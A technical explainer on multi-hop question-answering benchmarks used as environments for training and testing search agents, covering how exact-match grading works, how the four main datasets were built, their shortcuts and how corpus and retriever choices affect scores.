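# Multi-hop question answering with search as an agent environment: how final answers are graded

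## Multi-hop questions and agents that search for the answers

Multi-hop question answering is a natural language processing task in which a system must combine facts from two or more documents to answer a single question. Researchers often use four datasets, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, which were released between 2018 and 2022 as plain question sets to test how well a program could read and reason. Researchers now also use them to train and test search agents, which are language models that send queries to a search engine, read the results, search again if needed and then submit one short answer. The environment is the program around the model that gives it the question, runs the searches, ends the attempt and compares the submitted answer with the one stored in the dataset.

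### One episode from start to finish

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show a complete attempt by an agent they trained, built on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B. The question asks in which city and state the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious was born. The agent must first identify the singer, then find that person's birthplace. The singer is the bridge entity, the unnamed person, place or thing that links one fact to the next.

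The agent starts with the query "Curious fragrance information". A program called a retriever ranks passages against the query and returns the best few (three in this set-up). The passages come from a corpus, the text the agent can search, which here is a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The top result is the opening of the article on Curious, a perfume by Britney Spears for Elizabeth Arden. The agent now has the bridge entity, Britney Spears, and sends a second query, "Britney Spears birthplace". This returns part of her biography, including a sentence that gives her birthplace as McComb, Mississippi.

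The agent now has all it needs, yet it searches once more, for "McComb, Mississippi location", and learns that McComb is a city in Pike County before submitting "McComb, Mississippi". Jin and colleagues interpret the extra search as the model verifying its own conclusion. It looks more like confusion, because just before the search the model repeats the words "McComb, Mississippi" and then states that it needs to find out which city and state that is, though one transcript cannot settle the matter. The search used one of the four actions that the set-up allows and made no difference to the grade.

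A program compares the agent's answer with the reference answer, the one the dataset counts as correct. It first removes differences in capitals, punctuation and similar details. The exact match score is then 1 if the agent's answer equals a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. Here both are "McComb, Mississippi", so the score is 1. "McComb" alone would have scored 0 unless the dataset listed it as an alias, meaning another accepted wording. Jin and colleagues asked the same question of a version of the model they had trained without a search engine. It identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered "Houston", which scores 0.

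An episode is one complete attempt at a question, from the prompt to the final answer or the cut-off. Papers also call it a rollout or a trajectory. Episodes are used for training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and each update makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. This score is called the reward, and in Search-R1 it is the exact-match grade.

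### Why one search is often not enough

The simplest way to add search to a language model is to send the question to the retriever once and have the model answer from the results. For the Curious question, this would probably retrieve the passage about the perfume, but it would be unlikely to retrieve the biography of Britney Spears, since the question does not contain her name. A query that finds her biography is easy to write only after reading the passage about the perfume.

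Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, make the same point with a question about the country in which the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured. The Wikipedia page on Lost Gravity does not give the country, so a system must first work out that Mack Rides built it, and then search for that company. Their method, IRCoT, has the model write one sentence of reasoning at a time and uses each sentence as the next query. They limited IRCoT and a single search to 15 paragraphs each, and measured what share of the supporting passages (those a dataset marks as containing a needed fact) each one found. With a GPT-3 model writing the sentences, IRCoT's share was higher by 11.3 percentage points on HotpotQA, 12.5 on MuSiQue and 22.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

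Newer measurements in *DetouR* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) show the same pattern. They sent each question unchanged to BM25, a retriever that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. That one search found 66.6% of the supporting passages on HotpotQA and 61.2% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Follow-up searches can find many of the rest, but the agent has to recognise the bridge entity when it appears, and agents often don't. In one example, an agent had to find where Nancy Lincoln's husband was buried. Its first search returned her page, which links to her husband, Thomas Lincoln, but the agent then searched for a Joseph Hanks instead. On HotpotQA, the four agents tested never found some of the supporting passages, and between 53% and 73% of those were one link away from a page in the agents' own top three results.

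Not every question in these datasets has this structure. *HotpotQA* (2018) reports that 42% of the questions in its analysed sample required the reader to identify a bridge entity before taking the second step. Others compare two things that the question already names, such as which of two writers was born first, so an agent can write both queries at the start. Some questions that look like chains can also be answered without following the chain. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) reports a hand check of 100 HotpotQA bridge questions, of which only 27% needed multi-hop reasoning. That figure is probably too low for a search agent, because the check assumed that the reader had only a handful of supplied passages. Another 35% could be answered from one passage, mostly because the supplied passages contained only one candidate of the right type, such as a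 single actress who had held a government post, whereas Wikipedia contains many.

### A short history: from supplied passages to trained searchers

Multi-hop questions began as reading comprehension. In HotpotQA's "distractor" setting, as *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (2019) describes it, a system receives the question and ten paragraphs, two of which are relevant, so it does not need to search. HotpotQA's "full wiki" setting supplied no paragraphs, and some researchers built systems that searched in steps to handle it. *Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation* (2019) introduced GoldEn Retriever, which wrote a new query at each step of reasoning. Its query writer needed training data, which made the system harder to adapt to a new task.

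Large language models removed that need in 2022, when a few worked examples in the prompt became enough to make a model alternate between reasoning and searching. *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2023), first circulated in 2022, introduced Self-Ask, in which the model asks itself follow-up questions and a search engine can supply the answers. IRCoT followed in December. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022) came closest to the modern environment. It withheld HotpotQA's paragraphs and gave the model three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string within it, and finish with an answer. The paper's 540-billion-parameter model reached 27.4% exact match with ReAct, compared with 29.4% when it reasoned from memory without search. A combination of ReAct and repeated sampling from memory did best, at 35.1%.

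In March 2025 three groups replaced the worked examples with reinforcement learning. Besides Search-R1 there were Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSearch*, who trained only on MuSiQue, and Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, who trained on about 8,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. None of the three showed the model examples of good searching. The model tried, a program graded the final answer, and useful search habits emerged from that. All three groups then tested on the same four datasets. The exact-match scores that Jin and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-7B show how much the training mattered:

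| Method (exact match, %) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 18.3 | 25.0 | 3.1 | 12.0 |
| One search, using the question | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 20.8 |
| Repeated search by prompting (IRCoT) | 13.3 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 22.4 |
| Repeated search after training (Search-R1, base model) | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 |

In the third row, repeated search without training surprisingly did worse than a single search on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, despite the gains that Khot and colleagues had measured. A weaker model may write worse queries, but the grading may also contribute. In the ReSearch experiments, Chen and colleagues ran the same comparison on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and graded the answers twice, by exact match and with a judge model, a second language model that decides whether an answer is correct. On HotpotQA, a single search scored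 higher than IRCoT under exact match (31.9% to 30.3%) but lower under the judge (49.6% to 52.1%). The order also flipped on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so whether repeated search helped this untrained model depends on the grader.

### The same four datasets in autumn 2026

These datasets are old for the field, but they remain a standard testbed. Zou, Wang and colleagues (October 2026), in *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, train agents on HotpotQA and test them on all four. Their best 30-billion-parameter agent scores 48.9% on HotpotQA, 50.9% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 24.7% on MuSiQue and 59.2% on Bamboogle, all by exact match. They also report results on harder web-research tests, for which they trained a separate agent from the same base model with the same method but on different questions (OpenResearcher). That agent scores 6.4% on one of those tests,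 BrowseComp. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (November 2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, use the four datasets together with three single-hop ones as an environment called SearchQA, with 51,713 test questions and one reward at the end of each episode. *Search From the Start* (2026), which moves search into a model's initial training, also tests on all four but keeps only the two-hop questions from MuSiQue.

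Researchers can use these scores to compare methods by training the same model in two ways, running both agents on the same questions and seeing which one matches more reference answers. The models are small, so the scores don't show what the strongest systems of 2026 could do.

### What a matching answer can show

Papers report the final-answer score as a test result and often also use it as the training reward. *CO-GRAFT* (2026), which reuses the Search-R1 recipe, rewards exact match on the final answer, plus a small bonus for correct format, and reports exact match as its main result. When a score is used both ways, a fault in the grader affects what the agent learns and then misstates how good the agent is.

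All this relies heavily on one comparison of two short strings, at the end of an episode that may contain several queries and a dozen passages. What can we conclude about the agent if its final answer matches?

A matching answer does not prove that the search supplied it or that the reasoning was sound. In the table above, Qwen2.5-7B got a quarter of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions right with no search. Yao and colleagues read 50 ReAct episodes with matching answers and found invented facts or faulty reasoning in 6% of them.

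They also read 50 failed episodes, where the problem was larger. In 29% of these, the agent had given a right answer that did not exactly match the label. If that share held for all of ReAct's failures on HotpotQA, its true accuracy would be about 48% rather than the reported 27.4%. This estimate is rough because the sample had only 50 episodes, but even half the correction would be larger than most gains that papers report on these datasets.

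A failed exact match is also weak evidence that the search went wrong. Chen and colleagues sorted the wrong answers of their four DetouR agents by cause and found that the model had every supporting passage in 55% of the cases on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 57% on HotpotQA. They call these reading errors, but some may be correct answers in different words, because exact match determined which answers counted as wrong.

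## Choosing the questions: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle

The four standard datasets for search environments all pair each question with a short answer, but they differ in how the questions were made. People wrote the questions in HotpotQA and Bamboogle, a program filled in templates to make those in 2WikiMultiHopQA, and MuSiQue joins existing simple questions into longer ones. The method affects how often an agent needs a second search and how well it can do by guessing.

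### HotpotQA: questions about linked Wikipedia pages

Yang, Qi and colleagues built HotpotQA from an October 2017 copy of English Wikipedia. They recorded every link in the first paragraph of every article. A link usually means that two subjects are related, so two linked paragraphs are a promising source for a question that needs both. But many articles link to a country without having much else in common with it, and few people can write a good question about a technical topic like the IPv4 protocol. To avoid such links, the researchers kept only those to pages in categories they had checked by hand.

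A program then drew a linked pair at random, and a paid online worker, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, wrote a question that required both paragraphs. In one example, the first paragraph describes the only album by the band Malfunkshun and mentions that its singer, Andrew Wood, later joined Mother Love Bone. The second describes Mother Love Bone and mentions that Wood died days before the planned release of its debut album, "Apple". The worker asked which band Wood had belonged to earlier, but described him only as the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before "Apple" came out. Wood is the bridge entity and the answer is Malfunkshun. The worker also marked the sentences with the needed facts, which lets an environment check whether an agent found the right passages.

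For about a quarter of the questions, the program instead drew two items from one of 42 lists of similar things, and the worker wrote a question comparing them, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. The researchers deliberately included some yes/no questions among these. An agent can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" from the Iron Maiden article alone, but it needs both articles to answer "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" A guess at a yes/no question is right about half the time, but there are few such questions. *KGCaRe* (2026) uses a stratified sample of 500 validation questions, and 25 of them have a yes/no answer.

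The researchers collected 112,779 questions and sorted them by difficulty. They put 18,089 into the training set, about a fifth of its total, because the workers who wrote them had mostly produced questions that needed only one paragraph. Another 56,814 went into training because models of the time answered them correctly and with confidence. The researchers split the remaining hard questions among the training set, a validation set of 7,405 and two test sets of the same size, so the evaluation questions are ones that 2018 models found difficult. Because some training questions need only one paragraph, an agent trained on the full set will sometimes earn full reward for stopping after one search.

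### What "distractor" and "fullwiki" mean

HotpotQA has two official settings, distractor and fullwiki, whose names often appear in file names and descriptions of experiments. In the distractor setting, each question comes with ten paragraphs, two that the worker who wrote the question saw and eight that a word-matching search returned for it. The fullwiki setting supplies no paragraphs, and the system searches the first paragraphs of all of Wikipedia's more than five million articles. Both settings use the same validation questions.

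Yang and colleagues measured the difference with token F1, a score that gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the reference answer. Their model's score fell from 58.3 in the distractor setting to 34.4 in fullwiki. Most of that drop came from bridge questions, where the score fell from 59.1 to 30.4. On comparison questions, which usually name both things to look up, it fell only from 55.1 to 50.7.

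Research on search agents often uses a third arrangement. Zou and colleagues take all 90,447 training questions from the distractor file, leave the ten paragraphs out of the prompt and let the agent search a Wikipedia dump. This is reasonable because the environment needs only the question and the reference answer. But readers can't tell from the word "distractor" in such a paper what the agent read, and the scores are not comparable with old distractor results. Anyone who copies the arrangement should check that the supplied paragraphs are not passed to the agent, because some of them contain the answer.

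### The 2019 evidence that one passage was often enough

Two groups soon asked whether systems that did well in the distractor setting were combining facts at all. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues trained a model that read each of the ten paragraphs separately, so it could not connect them. It still scored 67.1 F1, compared with 69.8 for the best system they tested. They then gave people 200 bridge questions. Those who had all ten paragraphs scored 87.4 F1, and those missing one of the two needed paragraphs scored 82.1. Readers could often identify the answer from its type alone, for example when only one actress in the paragraphs had held a government post.

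Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scored each sentence on its own and picked the one most likely to contain the answer. It picked correctly for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. One question asks which city is home to the head office of the hotel company that the Oberoi family is part of. A model is meant to identify the company as the Oberoi Group and then find that its head office is in Delhi. But the sentence that mentions Delhi also contains the words "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can match it to the question directly. Chen and Durrett acknowledge that 57.2% probably somewhat overestimates the share of solvable questions, because a sentence can contain several plausible answers.

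Many shortcuts based on the type of answer disappear when the agent has to search. The one-paragraph model of Min and colleagues fell to 38.4 F1 when it had to find its own paragraphs, but much of that loss came from the retriever. With 500 retrieved paragraphs the model scored 39.1, and when the researchers added the two needed paragraphs to those 500, it scored 53.1. So even with hundreds of paragraphs to read, a model that reads them one at a time does well once the needed paragraphs are among them.

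Other shortcuts do not depend on the corpus. In the hand check of 100 bridge questions, 26 contained a redundant clue and 8 asked for a single fact. One question describes the founder of Kaiser Ventures as an American industrialist known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company has only one founder, so the rest of the description is unnecessary. This suggests that roughly a third of bridge questions need only one good search, even over all of Wikipedia. Yang and colleagues classified only 6% of their own sample of 100 as single-paragraph questions. The two samples differ slightly, but I'd guess most of the gap comes from whether a redundant clue counts as a hop.

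### 2WikiMultiHopQA: templates filled from a database

A year later, in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tried to guarantee that each question needed a second hop by having a program write the questions. They built them from Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object.

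One 2WikiMultiHopQA question starts from John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. The program that generates it follows the relation "father" to the 6th Earl, and again to the 5th. It checks that the 7th Earl's Wikipedia summary mentions the 6th Earl but not the 5th, and that the 6th Earl's summary mentions the 5th. A handwritten template then produces the question "Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter?"

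The dataset has four types of question:

- **Compositional** (45%) questions spell out both steps, as in "Why did the founder of Versus die?"
- **Comparison** (30%) questions name two things, as in "Who lived longer, Theodor Haecker or Harry Vaughan Watkins?"
- **Bridge-comparison** (21%) questions require a bridge entity for each side. To decide whether the directors of two films come from the same country, an agent needs four articles.
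- **Inference** (4%) questions, like the one about the Earl, merge two relations into one using one of 28 logical rules. The wording gives no hint of the person in between.

Guessing is a bigger problem in 2WikiMultiHopQA than in HotpotQA, because 31.2% of its answers are "yes" or "no". The dataset's creators balanced the two, so an agent that always answered "yes" would score about 16% if the validation set has the same mix. In *Can David Beat Goliath?*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent with an existing method, and it stopped searching altogether. It still scored 20.5% exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 12.9% on HotpotQA and 2.1% on MuSiQue.

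Ho and colleagues stored only one name for each answer, although Wikidata often lists several for the same person, so an agent can lose the point by giving another correct name.

2WikiMultiHopQA used a single-hop model to split its 192,606 questions. The model solved 154,878 of them, about four-fifths, and those went into the training set. The rest formed a harder training portion, a validation set and a test set, each with 12,576 questions. This filtering helped only moderately, since the single-hop model still scored 55.9 F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 64.6 on HotpotQA.

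### MuSiQue: simple questions joined into chains

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, tested for shortcuts while they were building the questions. Their process is easiest to follow with one of their two-hop examples:

1. They collected single-fact questions, each with the paragraph that answers it, from five existing datasets based on Wikipedia. They dropped any question on which five trained models all failed completely, since it was probably faulty.
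2. A program looked for pairs in which the second question contains the answer to the first. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, and another question asks "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?"
3. Trained models tried the second question with the name hidden, using the right paragraph and nine others. If they did too well, the researchers dropped it. They also dropped first questions that models could answer without any paragraph.
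4. The program joined the surviving pairs into structures of two to four hops.
5. Crowdworkers turned each structure into one question, here "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The answer is Hifikepunye Pohamba.

The third step kept only 26.5% of the second questions. Some of the longer questions are chains, such as a four-hop question that leads from the woman who brought Louis XVI style to the French court, through her mother, to the year Napoleon occupied Vienna. Others branch, so the agent has to find two separate facts and then combine them.

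The researchers then ran a one-paragraph model on all three datasets, with training sets of equal size. It scored 64.8 F1 on HotpotQA, 60.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. When they left out the shortcut filter, the MuSiQue score rose to 59.2.

MuSiQue's data split mattered even more. Its training set shares no single-fact question, answer or supporting paragraph with the evaluation sets. With a random split instead, the one-paragraph model scored 85.1, and a model that never saw the question scored 69.5. Other datasets that generate multi-hop questions by recombining a pool of facts could have the same problem if they are split at random.

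These tests used supplied paragraphs, but the chains should be at least as hard to shortcut in open search, because a question with the earlier answer missing, such as "Who succeeded ...?", is even vaguer against the whole of Wikipedia. The chains also make some questions awkward to read. One question asks for the number of Germans in Brazil, but identifies Brazil only as the "colonial holding in Aruba's continent" that "Prazeres's country" (Portugal) once governed. People scored 78.0 F1 on MuSiQue, compared with 84.5 on HotpotQA and 83.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so some of the difficulty comes from the questions and reference answers rather than the reasoning.

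MuSiQue's files include answer aliases, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) counts a match with any of them as correct. An environment that loads only the main answer will give lower scores for the same answers. Each question's identifier also includes its number of hops, which *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) uses to plan its searches. This makes it easy to report results by hop count, which is useful because scores fall as the number of hops rises. The best model that Trivedi and colleagues tested on the validation questions scored 57.9 F1 on two hops, 47.9 on three and 28.1 on four. Of the 2,417 validation questions, 1,252 have two hops, 760 have three and 405 have four, so a paper that keeps only the two-hop questions, as *Search From the Start* does, is reporting on the easier half.

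### Bamboogle: 125 questions that defeated a search engine

Press and colleagues wrote Bamboogle by hand to test whether a model could combine two facts it was unlikely to have seen together. They kept a two-hop question only if a popular search engine answered it incorrectly. For example, to answer the question of which rocket launched the first spacecraft to approach Uranus, the agent has to identify Voyager 2 and then find its rocket, the Titan IIIE.

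The questions passed the filter because a search engine failed to answer them directly in 2022. An agent today may need only one search, since a better retriever or a newer web page could connect the facts. Bamboogle also has no training set and no marked supporting passages, so an environment can grade the answer but has no labels for checking the search.

Bamboogle's main limitation is its small size. It has 125 questions, so each is worth 0.8 percentage points. Zou and colleagues report 59.2% for their best agent, only four questions ahead of the nearest competing method at 56.0%.

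### The four datasets side by side

The licences in this table come from a list by Han and colleagues. They found no licence in the public sources for MuSiQue or Bamboogle, so anyone who plans to redistribute the questions should check the current repositories.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation questions in common use | 7,405 | 12,576 | 2,417 | 125 |
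| Hops | Mostly 2 | 2 or 4 | 2 to 4 | 2 |
| Answer types | Names, dates, numbers, short phrases, yes/no | Names, dates, yes/no | Short text from a paragraph | Short factual answers |
| Yes/no answers | About 5% | 31.2% (whole dataset) | None by design | Not reported |
| Aliases supplied | No | No, in the original release | Yes | No |
| Supporting passages marked | Yes, with sentences | Yes, with sentences and triples | Yes, with sub-questions and their answers | No |
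| Licence | CC BY-SA 4.0 | Apache 2.0 | Not specified | Not specified |

### Why validation questions stand in for the test sets

The figures for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue in the first row are validation set sizes. The test answers for HotpotQA and MuSiQue are private. For HotpotQA, researchers get a test score by submitting a model to the leaderboard, as *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) explains. Private answers are inconvenient for testing a search agent, because the agent needs a running retriever and researchers often test it many times during training. Almost everyone uses the public validation questions instead.

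The drawback is that researchers can end up choosing a model and measuring it on the same questions. Zou and colleagues evaluate their agents every five training updates, up to update 80, and report one checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from that range. If the scores influence which checkpoint a team reports, the published figure will be a little too high, because the highest of 16 noisy scores is partly due to luck. The effect should be small on datasets with thousands of questions and larger on Bamboogle, which has 125.

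*Explainable Multi-hop Question Generation* (2024) avoids this problem by setting aside 500 HotpotQA training questions for such choices and using the 7,405 validation questions only for the final test. More search-agent papers should do this, since losing 500 of 90,447 training questions would hardly affect training.

Public answers can also leak into training data. Even with MuSiQue's careful split, *Compositional Self-Improvement* excluded 22 training questions that matched a validation question or one of its sub-questions. A text comparison like this takes little effort and is worth running before training. It cannot detect what a language model memorised earlier from the web, so checking for that requires testing the model without search.

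### Which dataset suits which purpose

HotpotQA is the natural first choice for training. It has about 90,000 questions written by people, on varied subjects and with few yes/no answers, but many can be answered with a single search. Adding MuSiQue's 19,938 training questions gives the agent more practice at continuing to search, and ReSearch trained on MuSiQue alone. 2WikiMultiHopQA has far more training questions than either, but an agent could learn its question templates and how often the answer is yes or no instead of learning to search better.

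MuSiQue is the best of the four for testing whether an agent can follow a chain, especially with its three- and four-hop questions. Its aliases also make it the fairest to answers worded differently. 2WikiMultiHopQA is more useful for finding which kind of reasoning fails, if the results separate the four question types and the yes/no answers. HotpotQA is better for checking performance on more natural wording and for comparing results with the many earlier papers that used it.

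Bamboogle works well as a quick check during development because an agent can finish it in minutes and a person can read every transcript. It is too small to show which of two similar methods is better.

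## Choosing what the agent can search: corpus and retriever

The difficulty of a HotpotQA question depends on what the agent can search. If the environment supplies the passages, the agent only has to read them. But if the agent has to search a copy of Wikipedia that lacks one of the two articles the question depends on, no query will find that article. Papers that report exact match on HotpotQA often differ in both corpus and retriever, so their scores may not measure the same task.

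### Five kinds of corpus

| Corpus | Size | Difficulty of finding the facts | Repeatability | Cost | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied passages | 10 or 20 per question | None, since there is no search | Full | Almost nothing | Reading-comprehension results |
| Pool of all questions' passages | Thousands to tens of thousands | Low | Full, with the same question sample | Runs on a laptop | Papers with the same pool |
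| 2018 Wikipedia dump | 21 million passages | High | Full, with the same index | A large server | Most trained search agents |
| Live search engine | The web | Changes over time | Poor | Thousands of dollars per training run | Very little |
| Simulated web | Chosen by the builder | Chosen by the builder | Full | Effort to build, then cheap | Papers with the same simulation |

HotpotQA's distractor setting and 2WikiMultiHopQA supply 10 passages per question, and MuSiQue supplies 20. These supplied passages are useful for debugging a new environment because the retriever cannot have caused a wrong answer.

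The next larger option is a pool, which combines the supplied passages for a sample of questions and removes duplicates. *ConRAG* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 validation questions from each dataset, which gave 9,811 passages for HotpotQA, 6,119 for 2WikiMultiHopQA and 11,656 for MuSiQue. Each pool contains every supporting passage for its questions and relatively little else. In the HotpotQA pool, up to one passage in five is a supporting passage for some question.

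Pools with the same dataset name can differ a lot in size. An unrelated method also called *ConRAG* (2026) pools the passages of all validation questions, which gives about 26,300 documents for MuSiQue and 56,700 for 2WikiMultiHopQA. The pools in the IRCoT experiments also included the passages of the training and test questions. A larger pool can make retrieval worse even when the added text is irrelevant. *Robustness of IR Models to Collection Growth* (MacAvaney, 2026) merged two collections with almost no topics in common, and every retrieval model tested got worse.

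A smaller corpus can still show which retriever is better. In *Q2D-Web*, Bykov (2026) cut a collection of 190 million web documents to a third of its size, keeping those that a group of retrievers had ranked highest. The order of the retrievers from best to worst stayed the same, while recall@1000 (the share of relevant documents among the first 1,000 results) rose by 3 to 7 points. But a pool of 10,000 passages is about one two-thousandth of the Wikipedia dump, so this result is only weak evidence that such small pools also preserve the order.

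The English Wikipedia dump of 20 December 2018, often called Wiki-18, contains 21 million passages of about 100 words each. Search-R1 and many later agents use it, so it is the best choice for comparing results with published work. It also covers the body of each article, whereas HotpotQA's official corpus has only first paragraphs.

A live search engine gives the agent far more text, but the builder no longer controls what a query returns. The first version of *DR Tulu* (2025), a research agent from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), trained with Google search, a page browser and a search tool for scientific papers. Its software had to cache results and stay within the services' rate limits. A cache makes repeated queries return the same results, but a new agent writes new queries, which search a web that has since changed. The web may also contain copies of the datasets, including their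 public validation answers, so a builder should block the sites that host them.

A simulated web is a local collection of pages fetched in advance and chosen to resemble what an agent would find online. DR Tulu's successor, discussed below, uses one for training.

### The common local set-up

Most local environments for these datasets combine the 2018 dump with E5, a neural network that turns a text into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. Texts with related meanings get similar vectors. The builder runs every passage through E5 once and stores the vectors in an index made with FAISS, a library for searching vectors.

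When the agent sends a query, the retriever turns it into a vector with the same network that encoded the passages. It scores each passage by the dot product of the two vectors and returns the highest-scoring passages to the agent. Unlike BM25, which needs shared words, E5 can match "where was she born" to a passage that says "a native of McComb".

*Search Tool Integration*, a guide in the documentation for the reinforcement learning library verl, describes this set-up. The files are a 60–70 GB download and take up about 132 GB on disk. The retriever runs as a separate server, which uses 5 to 7 GB of memory on each GPU and leaves the rest for training. The environment sends the server a list of queries and the number of passages to return, and gets back the passages with their similarity scores. The guide also describes a version that runs without GPUs, but warns that its lower precision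 makes training worse. A note from May 2026 says that verl's ready-made search tool has been removed, so builders now have to write their own.

Search agents usually retrieve three passages per query, as in Search-R1, or five. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, used five for their own agents but three when they reproduced Search-R1. Retrieving more passages makes each search more likely to find the needed fact, but it also fills more of the model's context. Five 100-word passages take up roughly 700 tokens (the word pieces a model reads), so ten searches would use most of the 8,192 tokens these agents had per episode.

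An agent can also search without a retriever. In *GrepSeek* (2026), the agent runs text-search commands directly on the dump file. It can look for an exact phrase, view the first three matches or count all the matches. This method needs no vectors and always gives the same results, but the agent has to guess words that appear in the passage.

### Exact and compressed indexes

An exact index, which FAISS calls "flat", compares the query with every passage. For 21 million passages, each stored as 768 four-byte numbers, it needs about 65 GB of memory. That is manageable for a single test run, but training sends many queries at once, and the exact index used by Jayadas and colleagues timed out under this load.

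They switched to a compressed index called IVF4096-SQ8, which needs less computation and memory. "IVF4096" means that the index sorts the passages into 4,096 groups of similar vectors and searches only the groups closest to the query. "SQ8" means that it rounds each number in the vectors to fit in one byte instead of four, which cuts the memory to about 16 GB. The index can miss a passage if it is in a group that the search skipped, or if rounding lowers its rank.

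The loss here was small, with recall@10, which counts only the first ten results, at 96 to 99% of the exact index's figure. Jayadas and colleagues noted this while setting up the system, not in a formal experiment, so other builders shouldn't rely on the number. A better check is to send a thousand questions to both indexes and compare as many top passages as the agent will see. If the agent sees three passages per query, recall@10 is too lenient because it also counts passages ranked fourth to tenth.

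### How much the retriever changes the score

Some compressed indexes lose much more. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately with each of four search engines over the 2018 dump, and tested each agent with the engine it had trained on. One engine returned random passages, one was BM25, and two used E5, one of them with an approximate index. That index used HNSW, a method that links similar vectors in a network and follows the links towards the query instead of checking every passage.

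| Search engine (exact match, %) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 21.7 | 26.9 | 5.8 | 23.4 |
| BM25 | 40.4 | 37.0 | 13.7 | 28.0 |
| E5, approximate index | 37.2 | 28.7 | 13.7 | 40.0 |
| E5, exact index | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 42.4 |

Switching from an exact to an approximate index, with the same encoder and corpus, lowered the score on 2WikiMultiHopQA by 9.5 points. Recall on that dataset fell from 19.8% to 14.6%, a much larger drop than Jayadas and colleagues found. A paper that specifies only "E5 on Wikipedia 2018" therefore omits the index type, which can affect the score more than the method being tested.

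In Jin and colleagues' experiments, BM25 beat the approximate E5 index on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and came within three points of the exact one. Questions in these two datasets usually contain the exact names of Wikipedia articles, and BM25 is good at matching names. Jin and colleagues rank BM25 below both versions of E5, which is true of the average over seven datasets, but three of those are single-hop. BM25 is a reasonable choice for a builder who doesn't have enough memory for E5, although it did badly on Bamboogle.

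The retriever also affected how often the agent learned to search. With random passages, the agent soon stopped searching, so the first row of the table is close to a closed-book score. With BM25, it searched increasingly often during training, apparently to make up for poor results. The E5 agents needed fewer searches.

A weak search engine can lower scores by making training less effective or by returning worse results during the test. Jin and colleagues also swapped the engines after training, which helps separate these effects. On Bamboogle, the agent trained with BM25 scored 28.0% when it kept BM25 and 42.4% when it switched to exact E5. The agent trained with exact E5 also scored 42.4%. On this dataset, training with BM25 seems to have done little harm, and almost all of the gap came from the engine used in the test.

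Google Search raised the three agents' scores further, to between 49.6% and 56.0%, without more training. Google's ranking and its larger corpus may both contribute to this gain. A team that tests a new method with Google and compares it with published results on the 2018 dump could therefore report a ten-point gain that didn't come from the method.

Some researchers now train the retriever too. In *BRIDGE*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues alternate between updating the agent and updating its retriever, and report gains of up to 9.6 points in average exact match over the other methods they tested. This is a legitimate way to build a better system, but the score then measures the retriever as well as the agent. It would help to also see the same agent's score with a standard retriever.

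### When the 2018 dump lacks a supporting passage

The retriever can't find a passage that isn't in the corpus. HotpotQA draws its questions from Wikipedia as of October 2017, 2WikiMultiHopQA from Wikipedia around 2020, and MuSiQue from five older datasets with different dates. The 2018 Wikipedia dump matches none of them exactly. An article may not have existed yet, or editors may have renamed it or removed the sentence that the question depends on. A newer dump would fill some of these gaps, but it would also contain newer facts that contradict old reference answers.

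*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) found that 295,331 supporting documents for the training and validation questions in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue are missing from the 2018 dump. How many facts are actually unavailable depends on how a match is defined, because a lightly edited paragraph could count as missing but still contain the answer.

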